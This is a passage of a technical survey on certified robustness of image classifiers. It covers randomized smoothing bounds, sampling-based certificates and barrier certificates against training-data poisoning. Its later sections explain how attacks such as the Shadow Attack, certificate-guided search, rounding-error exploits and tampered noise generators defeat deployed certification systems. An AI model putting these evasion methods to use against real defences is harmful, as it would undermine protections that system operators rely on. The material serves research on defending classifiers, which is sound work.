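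Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and f assigns A to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above one half. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, which moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. Is A still the more likely label for noisy copies of x + δ?

The tester knows only p, so she has to find the classifier with that p that loses the most votes when the noise moves. For any noisy image z, the density of the moved noise divided by the density of the original noise is

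exp( (2δ·(z − x) − |δ|²) / 2σ² ),

where |δ| is the Euclidean length of δ. This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. A loses the most votes if f returns A exactly where the ratio is lowest, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Any other classifier with the same p would have to give up some points on that side in exchange for equally probable points beyond the boundary. Those points become relatively more probable when the noise moves, so A would keep more votes. Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

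The flat boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. After the attacker moves the image straight towards it, A's probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ). This stays above one half as long as

|δ| < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With p = 99%, the radius is 2.33σ. A perturbation of length σ leaves A with at least 91% of the votes, and one of length 2σ leaves it with at least 63%.

With more than two labels, suppose no other label has a probability above q. The radius is then (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), or 1.06σ if p is 80% and q is 10%. Grouping all the other labels as B gives a smaller but still valid radius of 0.84σ. Cohen and colleagues use the grouped version in practice.

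The formula that Ford and colleagues used to predict the distance to the original network's nearest failure also gives 2.33σ for a 1% error rate in noise. That prediction could be far too high, because the network could fail in a tiny region right next to the image. But such a region takes almost no votes from A, so g still returns A inside it. Ford and colleagues assumed that the network's boundary was flat, whereas for g's radius a flat boundary is the worst case over all networks. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone can't justify a larger radius, because the classifier with the flat boundary fails just beyond this one.

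### 100,000 unanimous votes

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that label occurs. The fresh copies are necessary because the first 100 helped to choose the label. From the count, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most β. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the label and the radius. Otherwise, it abstains.

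When all N votes agree, the lower bound p is β^(1/N). This formula comes from replacing ε with 1 − p in the 688-draw rule and solving for p. For 100,000 votes and β = 0.001, p is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ.

| Unanimous votes N | Lower bound p, β = 0.001 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 688 | 0.990 | 2.33σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
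| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million votes, even for a base classifier that never makes a mistake. Reducing β is much less demanding. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the tester can lower it from one in a thousand to one in a billion and still certify a radius of 3.53σ.

The 0.001 is the chance that the noise draws lead the procedure to return a radius within which g changes its label, not a share of the perturbation set. If the radius is correct, g returns the same label for every perturbation shorter than it, including one chosen by an attacker who knows f, σ and the 100,000 draws. The chance applies to each image separately, so a tester who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to ten false certificates.

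### Who controls the noise

In the earlier sections, the tester used a random perturbation in place of the attacker's, but the attacker could choose a different one. With smoothing, the network receives both, as x + δ + noise. The attacker chooses δ, and the system then draws the noise from a distribution that the defender has fixed. The attacker can shift the centre of the noisy inputs but can't change their spread or choose the draw. Because the distributions of noisy inputs around x and x + δ overlap, the votes at x limit what the votes at x + δ can be.

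The comparison is easy for the linear classifier with 784 equal weights, because smoothing doesn't change a linear classifier's labels. The attack that lowered every pixel by r/2 has a Euclidean length of 14r, and the tester's uniform noise had almost no chance of revealing a failure. Normal noise with the same standard deviation, 0.58r, would also produce no failures in 100,000 draws. But the smoothing formula certifies a radius of only 2.2r from those draws, and no perturbation that short causes a failure.

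If she raises σ to 7r, about 2.3% of the votes are wrong, and the certified radius rises to about 13.8r, nearly the true distance. With a real network she can't raise σ so freely, because f has to recognise the image through the noise.

The argument also requires σ to be the same at x and at x + δ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets σ vary with the input to get good accuracy at both small and large radii, which a single noise level can't provide. On CIFAR-10, the options for σ are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Any such method must guarantee that a perturbation can't change the chosen σ, since otherwise the attacker would control part of the noise distribution.

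### What the deployed system has to do

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so an operator who runs f once per image to save time loses the guarantee. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) point out in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* that pruning or otherwise compressing f to speed up the votes changes the model, so the earlier guarantee may no longer hold.

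Voting over random samples takes considerable computing time. On the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used, certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 votes took 110 seconds. Labelling one with 100 votes, without computing a radius, took 0.15 seconds. At that rate, the card could label fewer than seven images a second, too few for the camera in the previous section, which takes 30 frames a second, although newer hardware would narrow the gap.

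With so few votes, the deployed system only approximates g. It applies a statistical test to the two leading labels and abstains if the result is too close. The probability that it returns a label other than g's is at most the test's significance level. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can exploit the abstentions by choosing a perturbation inside the certified radius that leaves the correct label only slightly ahead.

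Suppose p is 99% and the base classifier has the worst-case flat boundary. A perturbation of 2σ then lowers the correct label's probability to 63%. With 100 votes and a test level of 0.001, a label needs at least 67 votes, so the system abstains about three times in four. With 1,000 votes, it would almost never abstain. On unperturbed ImageNet images, the abstention rate was 12% with 100 votes and 4% with 1,000. If the system can safely pass an image to a person when it abstains, the attack may only be a nuisance. A system that has to act on every image needs more votes or a smaller certified radius.

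### From Euclidean distance to pixels

Normal noise gives a radius in Euclidean distance, whereas the earlier examples limited the change to each number in the image separately. If an attacker changes all n numbers by s, the perturbation has length s√n, so a Euclidean radius R covers such changes only up to s = R/√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a radius of 0.5 covers a change of 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255, in every number at once. Covering the 8/255 used in the first section would require a radius of about 1.74.

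*Certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of test images that the system labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. Cohen and colleagues report these results for 500 ImageNet photographs, using the best σ for each radius. The last column converts each radius for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Euclidean radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Change covered in every number |
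|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

At the first two radii, the certificate doesn't cover changing every number in the image by even one brightness level, but it does cover large changes to a few pixels. For example, a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 levels, or 100 pixels by 25 levels each.

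Certifying changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value of such a photograph would require a radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range.

Kumari and colleagues review proofs that changing the noise distribution can't avoid the loss for methods that use only the vote probabilities. When the change to each number has its own limit, the best radius these methods can achieve shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Kumari and colleagues also describe a method that certifies a larger Euclidean radius by sampling from a second noise distribution, but it requires more computation.

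Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic because larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels shrinks a 224-by-224 photograph to 56 by 56 and cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter, so the larger version should remain recognisable at four times the σ that the smaller one tolerates. Since √n is also four times larger, the guarantee per pixel would stay the same. The argument holds only if the base classifier makes full use of the extra pixels.

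### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so researchers can improve certified accuracy by making f better at recognising noisy images. For example, f can use a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images from noise, to remove most of the noise before classifying the image. For ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* combines a denoiser of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million. Together they are far too large for exact verification to be practical.

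Denoisers make mistakes when the noise is strong, and the classifier then receives images unlike those it was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to be robust to these mistakes. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1.25 from 89.8%, the best earlier result in its comparison, to 92.0%. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels, so this radius covers a change of about 11/255 in every pixel.

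For CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 84.3% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier method it lists. At a radius of 3.0, the figures are 76.1% and 29.2%. These radii limit the sum of all the changes in the image. A sum of 0.5 spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values is 0.04/255 each, so the 84.3% isn't comparable with results for a Euclidean radius of 0.5.

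The method saves time by replacing many of the votes with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the image. The radius is a worst-case guarantee only if the calculation accounts for the error in that approximation. The previous section's example of a bend near the corner of the perturbation set shows that a linear fit can look perfect on random samples and still be badly wrong where an attack takes place.

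### Random images, worst-case perturbations

The other way to cover every perturbation is to sample only what the attacker can't choose, as in the first section's example of 688 random images with a proof for each.

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) extends this to many radii at once. For each sampled image, the tester measures the network's confidence in its label and the distance to the nearest input with a different label. Networks tend to be more robust where they are more confident, so a single radius for all images would understate their robustness. The tester therefore aims to show, for each confidence level κ, that nearly all images with at least that confidence are safe up to some distance ρ.

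If she picked κ and ρ to suit the sample, the 688-draw rule would no longer apply, because she would have used the sample to choose the claim. Scenario optimisation solves the same problem for designs. Blohm and colleagues solve it with an *ε-net*, a sample that contains at least one point from every region of probability ε or more within a given family of regions.

Each image is a point on a plot, with distance on one axis and confidence on the other. The counterexamples to a claim (ρ, κ) are the points with a distance below ρ and a confidence of κ or more, which fill one corner of the plot. If the sample is an ε-net for all such corners and contains no counterexample to a claim, the counterexamples to that claim have a total probability below ε. This holds for every claim at once, so the tester may choose ρ and κ after seeing the data.

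The number of samples depends on how flexible the family of regions is. The standard measure is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the regions can separate in every possible way. For these corners it is 2, whatever the network or the number of pixels. A sample of s images is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − β if

s ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) · (ln(1/β) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))).

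With ε = 0.0001 and β = 0.005, this gives 989,534 images. The simple rule for a single claim fixed in advance would need about 53,000, so allowing the claim to be chosen afterwards requires about 19 times as many images.

If only a few images have very high confidence, counterexamples could be a large share of them even when the overall probability of a counterexample is small. Blohm and colleagues therefore make claims only for confidence levels that at least 1% of images reach, and allow another 0.005 for the chance that they misjudge this share. Dividing the overall bound of 0.0001 by 1% gives a bound of 1%. So, with 99% statistical confidence, fewer than 1% of images at or above the chosen confidence level have a failure closer than ρ.

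The earlier paper *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) also uses ε-nets, but applies them to a classifier that a learner has chosen using the sample. The relevant VC dimension then depends on all the classifiers the learner could have chosen. Blohm and colleagues avoid this dependence by fixing the network before they draw the sample.

The sample size doesn't depend on the input dimension because the difficult search over 784 pixels happens within the check on each image. Exact verification is extremely slow for all but small networks, so Blohm and colleagues use auto_LiRPA, a tool that calculates bounds layer by layer, for most of their proofs. It may report a shorter safe distance than the true one, which makes the claims weaker but keeps them valid. With a looser ε of 0.0025, they had to check 31,635 MNIST images for each network. This took about eight minutes for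 a network with 39,000 parameters and about four hours for one with 1.7 million.

The guarantee applies to randomly drawn images. It covers an attacker who perturbs such an image, but the system can't use it to judge the safety of an image that an attacker has already perturbed. Suppose the system classifies an image with 99% confidence and looks up the matching distance. If the image came from an attacker, it was not a random draw and may be one of the rare counterexamples. A proof for every image above that confidence level would cover this case, but such proofs have so far been practical only for networks with a few hundred parameters.

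### When the check is an attack

Blohm and colleagues used PGD, which takes less computation per image than auto_LiRPA, to measure the distance for all their CIFAR-10 networks. They took up to 500 steps of 0.1/256 each and recorded the distance to the first adversarial example. This distance is an upper bound on the true one, since a better attack might find a closer adversarial example.

The mathematics still works with PGD, but it supports a different claim, that for nearly all images above the confidence level, *this PGD procedure* would find no failure closer than ρ. A network with corrupted gradients, such as k-Winners-Take-All from the first section, could get an excellent result because PGD misses nearby failures. The million samples show that PGD's results on new images will be similar, but not what an attacker who adapts his method to the network would find.

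Blohm and colleagues tested their claims on unseen images in 230 trials on 40 networks, and 211 trials were consistent with the guarantee. These included 78 of the 80 proof-based trials and 133 of the 150 PGD trials. The proof-based claims allowed a failure rate of 5% among confident images, while the PGD claims allowed 1%, so the difference in results doesn't show that the proof-based claims were more accurate. The test also used the same check as the original sample, so it couldn't reveal failures that PGD missed both times.

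Some of the inconsistent trials may simply be due to how the CIFAR-10 images were produced. Almost a million images came from adding noise to about 10,000 held-out photographs, with roughly 99 noisy copies of each. The theorem requires independent draws from the distribution of real photographs, and these copies do not meet that requirement. The paper itself suggests that a difference between the noisy copies and real images may explain some of the violations.

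### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also be able to alter a network's training images, which is called data poisoning. In *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, Taheri and Zamani (2026) aim to certify the largest change to these images that cannot lower the trained network's accuracy too far. Their method builds on *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) and combines a worst-case argument with a check based on sampling.

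The worst-case argument uses a *barrier certificate*, a tool from control theory for proving that a system never enters a forbidden region. Here the system is the training process, and its state is the network's current weights θ. Weights are unsafe if the network's accuracy is more than a chosen amount below that of a network trained on clean data. Taheri and colleagues look for a function B with three properties:

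- B(θ) ≤ 0 for all permitted starting weights.
- B(θ) > 0 for all unsafe weights.
- If B(θ) ≤ 0, then B is still at most 0 after one more training step, for every poisoning within the radius.

If these properties hold everywhere, B starts at or below zero and can never rise above it, so no poisoning within the radius can make training end with unsafe weights.

Training usually involves chance as well, for example in the order of the images, so the 2026 version requires only that B doesn't rise on average. Suppose B is never negative, starts at 0.05 or less, and is at least 1 for unsafe final weights. By Markov's inequality, training then ends with unsafe weights at most 5% of the time, whatever the poisoning. This randomness is harmless, like the noise in smoothing, as long as it comes from the defender's own training process.

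The hard part is showing that B has these properties. Taheri and colleagues use a neural network for B, train it on weights from a finite number of poisoned training runs, and then check it with a scenario program on fresh runs. The program's only variable is the slack with which the properties hold on every sample, so the 688-draw rule applies again, and the check takes 688 complete training runs for ε = 1% and β = 0.001.

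Solving the robust program would give 100% certainty, but the paper considers it intractable. Its theorem therefore covers all poisonings within the radius "with the violation probability of at most ϵ". This means the scenario step leaves a set of weights and poisonings, with probability up to ε under the tester's sampling procedure, on which B may lack the required properties. An attacker who knows the training code could look for a poisoning that takes the weights into that set. If the third property fails at even one step, B no longer rules out an unsafe result.

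Several details of the sampling make the gap more serious:

- The training runs use poisoning sizes spaced evenly over a range. If poisoning succeeds only when its size is within 1% of the maximum, about 1% of the runs would show it, yet an attacker would normally use the maximum.
- In the main description of the method, each run supplies only its starting and final weights. The tester therefore doesn't check the third property at the steps in between.
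- If B fails the check, the tester reduces the radius and tries again. After K attempts, the chance of a false certificate is up to Kβ, as with the M designs in the section on scenario optimisation.

A tester could also skip the barrier and measure the accuracy of each network from the 688 poisoned training runs. If no network lost too much accuracy, she could report that at most 1% of such runs produce one that does. The barrier adds protection against chosen poisonings only if someone proves that its properties also hold between the samples.

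Taheri and Zamani also obtain their final guarantee through a scenario program, so the same gap probably remains in the 2026 version. The scenario step adds a second probability to the one from the defender's training process. This second probability depends on which poisonings the tester sampled, and the attacker can choose others. Taheri and Zamani present the result as covering any attacker within the radius with a certified probability, but that description would be accurate only if the training process were the sole source of uncertainty.

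Other methods do cover every permitted poisoning. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) bounds the effect of any change to a limited number of training examples, even if the attacker adapts to the training process. Taheri and colleagues object that these bounds tend to become loose as training goes on.

Defenders can also add their own noise to the training data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends smoothing beyond normally distributed noise and applies it to attackers who change training labels. Suppose there are two labels. The defender flips each training label with probability 30%, trains a network, and repeats this many times. The networks then vote on a test image. If the attacker changes one training label, the chance that a network is trained on its original value falls from 70% to 30%. By the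 Neyman–Pearson argument, a label with at least 79% of the vote probability still wins, whichever training label the attacker changed.

Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of noise by training with DP-SGD, which adds noise to the gradients, and applying smoothing at test time. They derive a joint guarantee against an attacker who alters both the training data and the image to be classified.

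## How have attacks evaded certificates that are mathematically valid?

PROVERO's certificates allow some failures within the certified radius, so an attacker who finds one there has not refuted the certificate. Smoothing certificates are stricter because they guarantee that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within the certified radius R, apart from a small chance β that the votes were misleading. Attackers have still fooled systems that issue smoothing certificates.

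None of the attacks in this section refuted a certification theorem. The theorem covers only perturbations shorter than R, and it assumes an ideal vote, exact arithmetic and normally distributed noise with the stated σ. Each attack either used a longer perturbation or exploited a system that didn't meet one of these assumptions.

### A valid certificate for the wrong label

Suppose a system labels each image it receives, computes a certified radius around it, and trusts the label if the radius is large. A large radius means that similar images get the same label, but an attacker may already have changed the image, so that label may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the certified radius around a misclassified image to measure how strong an attack is.

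Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, introduced the Shadow Attack, which exploits this weakness. Ordinary PGD keeps a perturbation inconspicuous by limiting its size. The Shadow Attack does not limit size and instead penalises changes that people tend to notice, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, shifts in overall colour balance and unequal changes to red, green and blue. The result often looks like a soft shadow across the picture. To obtain a large certified radius as well as a wrong label, the attacker optimises the average result over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that nearly all of them receive the same wrong label.

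The perturbation has to be fairly large. If the original image has a certified radius of 0.47 and the attack image has a different label and a certified radius of 0.65, the two certified regions can't overlap, so the images must be at least 1.12 apart in ℓ2 distance. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is only about 5/255 per value, which is hard to see if the change is smooth.

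One version of the attack, which could change the three colours separately, found an adversarial example for every test image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. A more restricted version, which changed all three equally, succeeded for 98.5% of those images. The table compares the average certified radii.

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
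| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that their attack images have larger radii on average than natural images. This is true for CIFAR-10 and, barely, for ImageNet at σ = 0.25, but in the other two ImageNet rows the natural images have larger average radii. One reason may be that, to save computing time, they tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels for each ImageNet photograph. Trying more labels could have increased the radii but not reduced them.

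For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, rejecting images with small radii would be counterproductive because the attack images' radii are larger and less spread out than those of natural images. A threshold of 0.5 would probably reject about half of the natural images and far fewer of the attack images.

The weakness isn't specific to sampling. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, a method that trains networks so that a verifier can calculate worst-case bounds for them without random samples. For CIFAR-10 networks trained and tested at a radius of 8/255, about 33% of the attack images had a wrong label and a certificate. Only 28% to 29% of natural images had a correct label and a certificate. (For a radius of 2/255, the paper's text puts the attack's rate at roughly 15%, but the error rates in its own table imply close to half.)

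The theorem holds here, and Ghiasi and colleagues accept that the certificates remain technically correct. But it does not rule out the attack, because the attacker's perturbation is larger than the certified radius around the original image. An operator misapplies the theorem if she takes a large radius R as evidence that the label is right. She can conclude only that an attacker who changed the image by less than R did not change its label, which is useful if she has another reason to think attackers are limited to such small changes.

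### Just outside the radius

Certificates can also help an attacker find small perturbations that work. If an image has a certified radius of 0.5, he knows that searching within 0.5 of it would be a waste of time. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, turned this into a search method:

- The attacker finds the direction in which the leading label loses ground fastest, and takes a step slightly longer than the certified radius.
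- If the label hasn't changed, he computes the radius at the new point and steps beyond that too.
- Once the label changes, he computes the radius around the wrongly labelled image. If it is 0.2, he can move almost 0.2 back towards the original and keep the wrong label. He repeats this to shorten the perturbation.

Cullen and colleagues tested the method on smoothed ResNet-18 networks. The table shows the share of images on which each attack succeeded and how far its successful perturbations typically went beyond the certified radius.

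| Dataset | σ | Guided attack: success | Distance beyond radius | PGD: success | Distance beyond radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 90% | 99% | 123% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 56% | 92% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 56% | 99% | 77% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 127% | 82% | 211% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 157% | 91% | 188% |

For CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the two attacks succeeded about equally often, so the shorter perturbations are a real improvement. The ImageNet comparison is less clear because the distances include only successful attacks. The guided attack failed on many more images than PGD did, so it may have succeeded mainly on the easier ones. At σ = 0.5, the guided attack took about 4.5 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 51 seconds for PGD.

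The attack results also show that the certified radius can't be very far below the true safe distance. No failure can be closer than the certified radius, and the attack found one at the distance it reached. For a typical CIFAR-10 image with a certified radius of 0.5, the nearest failure is therefore between 0.5 and about 0.78 away.

Cullen and colleagues state that their attack does not compromise the certificate of any individual image. The theorem is true and correctly applied, but it does not cover these failures, which lie outside the certified radius. They worry that publishing a radius helps attackers, and that users unfamiliar with certification may expect more protection than it gives. They recommend keeping both the radii and the vote shares confidential, since anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate the radius.

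Keeping the radii secret would make the attack harder for an outsider who sees only labels, but it wouldn't stop a white-box attacker, who can run the votes and compute the radii himself. Cullen and colleagues left the question of how much protection secrecy gives to future work.

### A long way outside the radius

*Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the argument behind smoothing to guarantee an attack's success rate. The attacker looks for an image whose noisy copies mostly get a wrong label. The attacker then submits, say, 1,000 noisy copies and uses the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a lower bound p′ on the share of all such copies that would be mislabeled.

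The attacker would like this image to be closer to the original. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if he needs a success rate of only p, he can move the centre of the noise by up to

σ(Φ⁻¹(p′) − Φ⁻¹(p))

without any further queries. With σ = 0.25, a measured rate of 99% and a required rate of 90%, he can move it by 0.26. He can then measure the rate again and repeat the step. When he has finished, he can draw any number of new attack images, each with at least a 90% chance of success, without trying them out first. This helps him against defences that watch for a series of similar queries. One such detector, Blacklight, caught none of the attack's queries.

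Hong and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on noisy images, as base classifiers for smoothing usually are. For the classifier trained with σ = 0.25, they could guarantee a 90% attack success rate on 87.2% of the test images. They concluded that the certified accuracy of smoothing at this σ is at most 12.8%.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because certified accuracy always refers to a particular radius, and these perturbations were far longer than any radius that smoothing would certify. The next table compares the average perturbation with the largest possible radius, which requires all 100,000 votes to agree.

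| σ used in training | Average length of perturbation | Largest certified radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 13.9 | 0.46 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 16.1 | 0.95 | 17 |
| 0.50 | 15.8 | 1.91 | 8 |

Most of this length comes from the attacker's own noise. Normal noise with σ = 0.25 on 3,072 numbers has a typical length of 13.9 before clipping to the permitted brightness range. A perturbation of length 16.1, spread evenly, would change every number by about 74/255, which anyone would notice. Against other defences, Hong and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.025, which has a typical length of 1.4, still more than 0.95.

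Hong and colleagues didn't run the smoothing procedure to check which images it would certify. Their theorem and the smoothing theorem are both true. They don't conflict because Hong's theorem describes noise around a distant image, while the smoothing theorem covers a small region around the original. The 12.8% figure misapplies the attack's guarantee to distances that were never tested in the attack.

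### Fewer votes than the theorem assumes

A deployed system takes a limited number of votes, so it only approximates the ideal smoothed classifier. In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested the practical effect of this difference by attacking smoothed versions of ResNet50 on 200 ImageNet photographs. They used three black-box attacks that use only the returned label, with up to 2,000 queries per image.

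The attacks needed perturbations at least 30 times as long as the certified radii, so these results do not contradict the theorem. They do suggest that configuring the system for large certified radii can conflict with making it hard to attack. Large certified radii require many votes and a large σ, but in these tests all three attacks needed longer perturbations when the system used fewer votes. Increasing σ did not make the network clearly harder to attack, and it reduced accuracy on unperturbed images by about 3% at σ = 0.05 and about 12% at σ = 0.15.

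Maho and colleagues attribute the effect of fewer votes to how the attacks search. All three look for the boundary between two labels by repeatedly halving the distance between an image with the right label and one with the wrong label. With few votes, the label of an image near the boundary varies from one query to the next, so the search may end in the wrong place. One attack, RayS, uses this search only to shorten its perturbations, and fewer votes hindered it less than they hindered the other two.

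This extra protection may not last against an adaptive attacker. Random answers disrupt attacks that assume a fixed boundary, much as obfuscated gradients disrupt PGD. The attacker could submit each image several times and use the most common answer, just as Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over a randomised defence. This would take more queries, but an operator who reduces the number of votes to make attacks harder gives up certified radius for unproven protection.

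An attacker can also succeed by repetition if the system takes too few votes. Suppose he picks an image inside the certified region for which each vote has a 60% chance of going to the correct label. The ideal classifier always labels this image correctly, but a system that takes 100 votes and returns the majority label will be wrong about 1.7% of the time. If the attacker submits the image 1,000 times, he can expect about 17 wrong answers. With 10,000 votes per submission, he would almost never get one.

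Cohen and colleagues' procedure prevents this by abstaining when the vote is close. With 100 votes and a test level of 0.001, the wrong label would need at least 67 votes to be returned, which would happen less than once in ten million tries. An operator who skips the abstention step and still relies on the certificate misapplies the theorem, because her system no longer behaves like the classifier the theorem describes.

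### Rounding errors

Certificate proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually round each result to a fixed number of digits. For a linear classifier with weights w and constant b, the exact safe radius at input x is |w·x + b| / |w|. If rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large, a perturbation within it may change the classification.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for certificates that fail because of rounding errors. Their attack moves straight towards the decision boundary as far as the computed radius allows, then tries thousands of neighbouring perturbations that differ only in the last few digits. PGD wouldn't find these failures, because rounding errors don't follow the gradient. In one example, a classifier of handwritten digits had a computed radius of 333.6087764918925, with pixel values from 0 to 255. A slightly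 shorter perturbation, with a computed length of 333.6087764918924, changed the label.

The computer may also have rounded the length of the perturbation down, so Jin and colleagues reported a lenient count of successes based on the computed length and a strict count based on an upper bound on the true length. Only the strict count proves that a failure lies inside the computed radius.

| Target | Lenient count | Strict count |
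|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, highest rate | 23.24% | 0.16% |

The lenient rate for random classifiers levels off near 50%, probably because rounding is about as likely to lower the radius as to raise it. Jin and colleagues used only the lenient count for neural networks. For a normally trained network with 100 hidden units, a verifier based on integer programming certified 1,531 of the 9,671 regions (16%) in which they had found an adversarial example. The strict rate would probably be lower.

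They also report success rates of up to 21% against randomised smoothing, but rounding may have little to do with those. At σ = 7, the rate fell from 21.1% with 100 votes to 4.8% with 10,000. Taking more votes would reduce errors from close votes that much, but not errors from rounding the radius. The attack tried 1,000 nearly identical perturbations of each image and succeeded if any of them changed the result. This gave it about the same advantage as submitting one image 1,000 times.

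*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the smoothing result and raises a similar objection. A wrong label from a vote over a limited number of samples may be due to chance, so an attacker who claims to have broken a certificate should show, with a stated confidence, that the ideal classifier changes its label. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the failure probability that smoothing already allows.

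For most networks, a failure at the thirteenth decimal place does no practical harm, because the attacker could get the same result by moving very slightly outside the radius. But in an extreme example, Jin and colleagues combined inputs in the billions with weights of a few billionths, and the rounding error in the radius reached about 1,000. Subtracting a small fixed amount such as 0.1 from every radius is therefore not a safe fix.

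*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives another example, a toy network that takes one input x and computes two scores, a tiny number times x and the same number times −x. Its label depends only on whether x is positive or negative. Because of rounding, an earlier certification program calculated a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0 for this network, which would mean that no change to x can affect the scores. Any input other than zero would then appear safe at every radius, even though changing its sign changes the label. Someone who supplies a network for certification could exploit this error.

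In all these cases, the theorem is true of exact arithmetic and misapplied to a program that rounds. Researchers have found several ways to close the gap:

- Jin and colleagues replace each number with a range that is certain to contain it. They round the lower end down and the upper end up at every step, and report the lower end of the final range as the radius. This reduced their attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero under both counts.
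- The 2025 certifier calculates with exact fractions. For the toy network, it gives a safe Lipschitz bound of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹².
- *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) keeps the Lipschitz constant for exact arithmetic and adds a separate limit on how far rounding can shift the network's outputs, for every input within the radius. On every model tested except those for CIFAR-10, this cost little in the share of test images that were both correct and certified.

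### Noise from a tampered generator

Smoothing also depends on the defender controlling the noise. In practice, a pseudorandom number generator produces the noise, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) considers an attacker who can tamper with this generator. The attacks first substitute a different noise distribution and then alter the bit stream used to compute the noise. The attacker doesn't need to change the network or the program that calculates the radius. The paper acknowledges that such access may seem unrealistic, but notes that attackers have had it before.

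A linear classifier shows how much tampering with the noise can inflate the certified radius. Suppose an image is 0.6 from the boundary and the defender chooses σ = 0.5. With the correct noise, 88.5% of the votes are right, and the formula gives a radius of 0.6, which is exact if we ignore sampling error. If the attacker secretly halves the noise, 99.2% of the votes are right, but the program still multiplies by 0.5 and reports a radius of 1.2. The certified region then includes perturbations of size 0.6 to 1.2 that cross the boundary and change the prediction.

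If the attacker doubles the noise instead, only 72.6% of the votes are correct, and the reported radius falls to 0.3. The classifier is no easier to fool than before, but a system that accepts only images with large radii may start to reject legitimate ones. The paper treats this as a denial-of-service attack.

The theorem is true in both cases, but the operator misapplies it because the noise does not have the σ she enters into the formula. More votes would not help, since every vote would use the same altered noise, so she would have to check the generator itself.

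## What remains of the guarantee when inputs no longer follow the sampled distribution?

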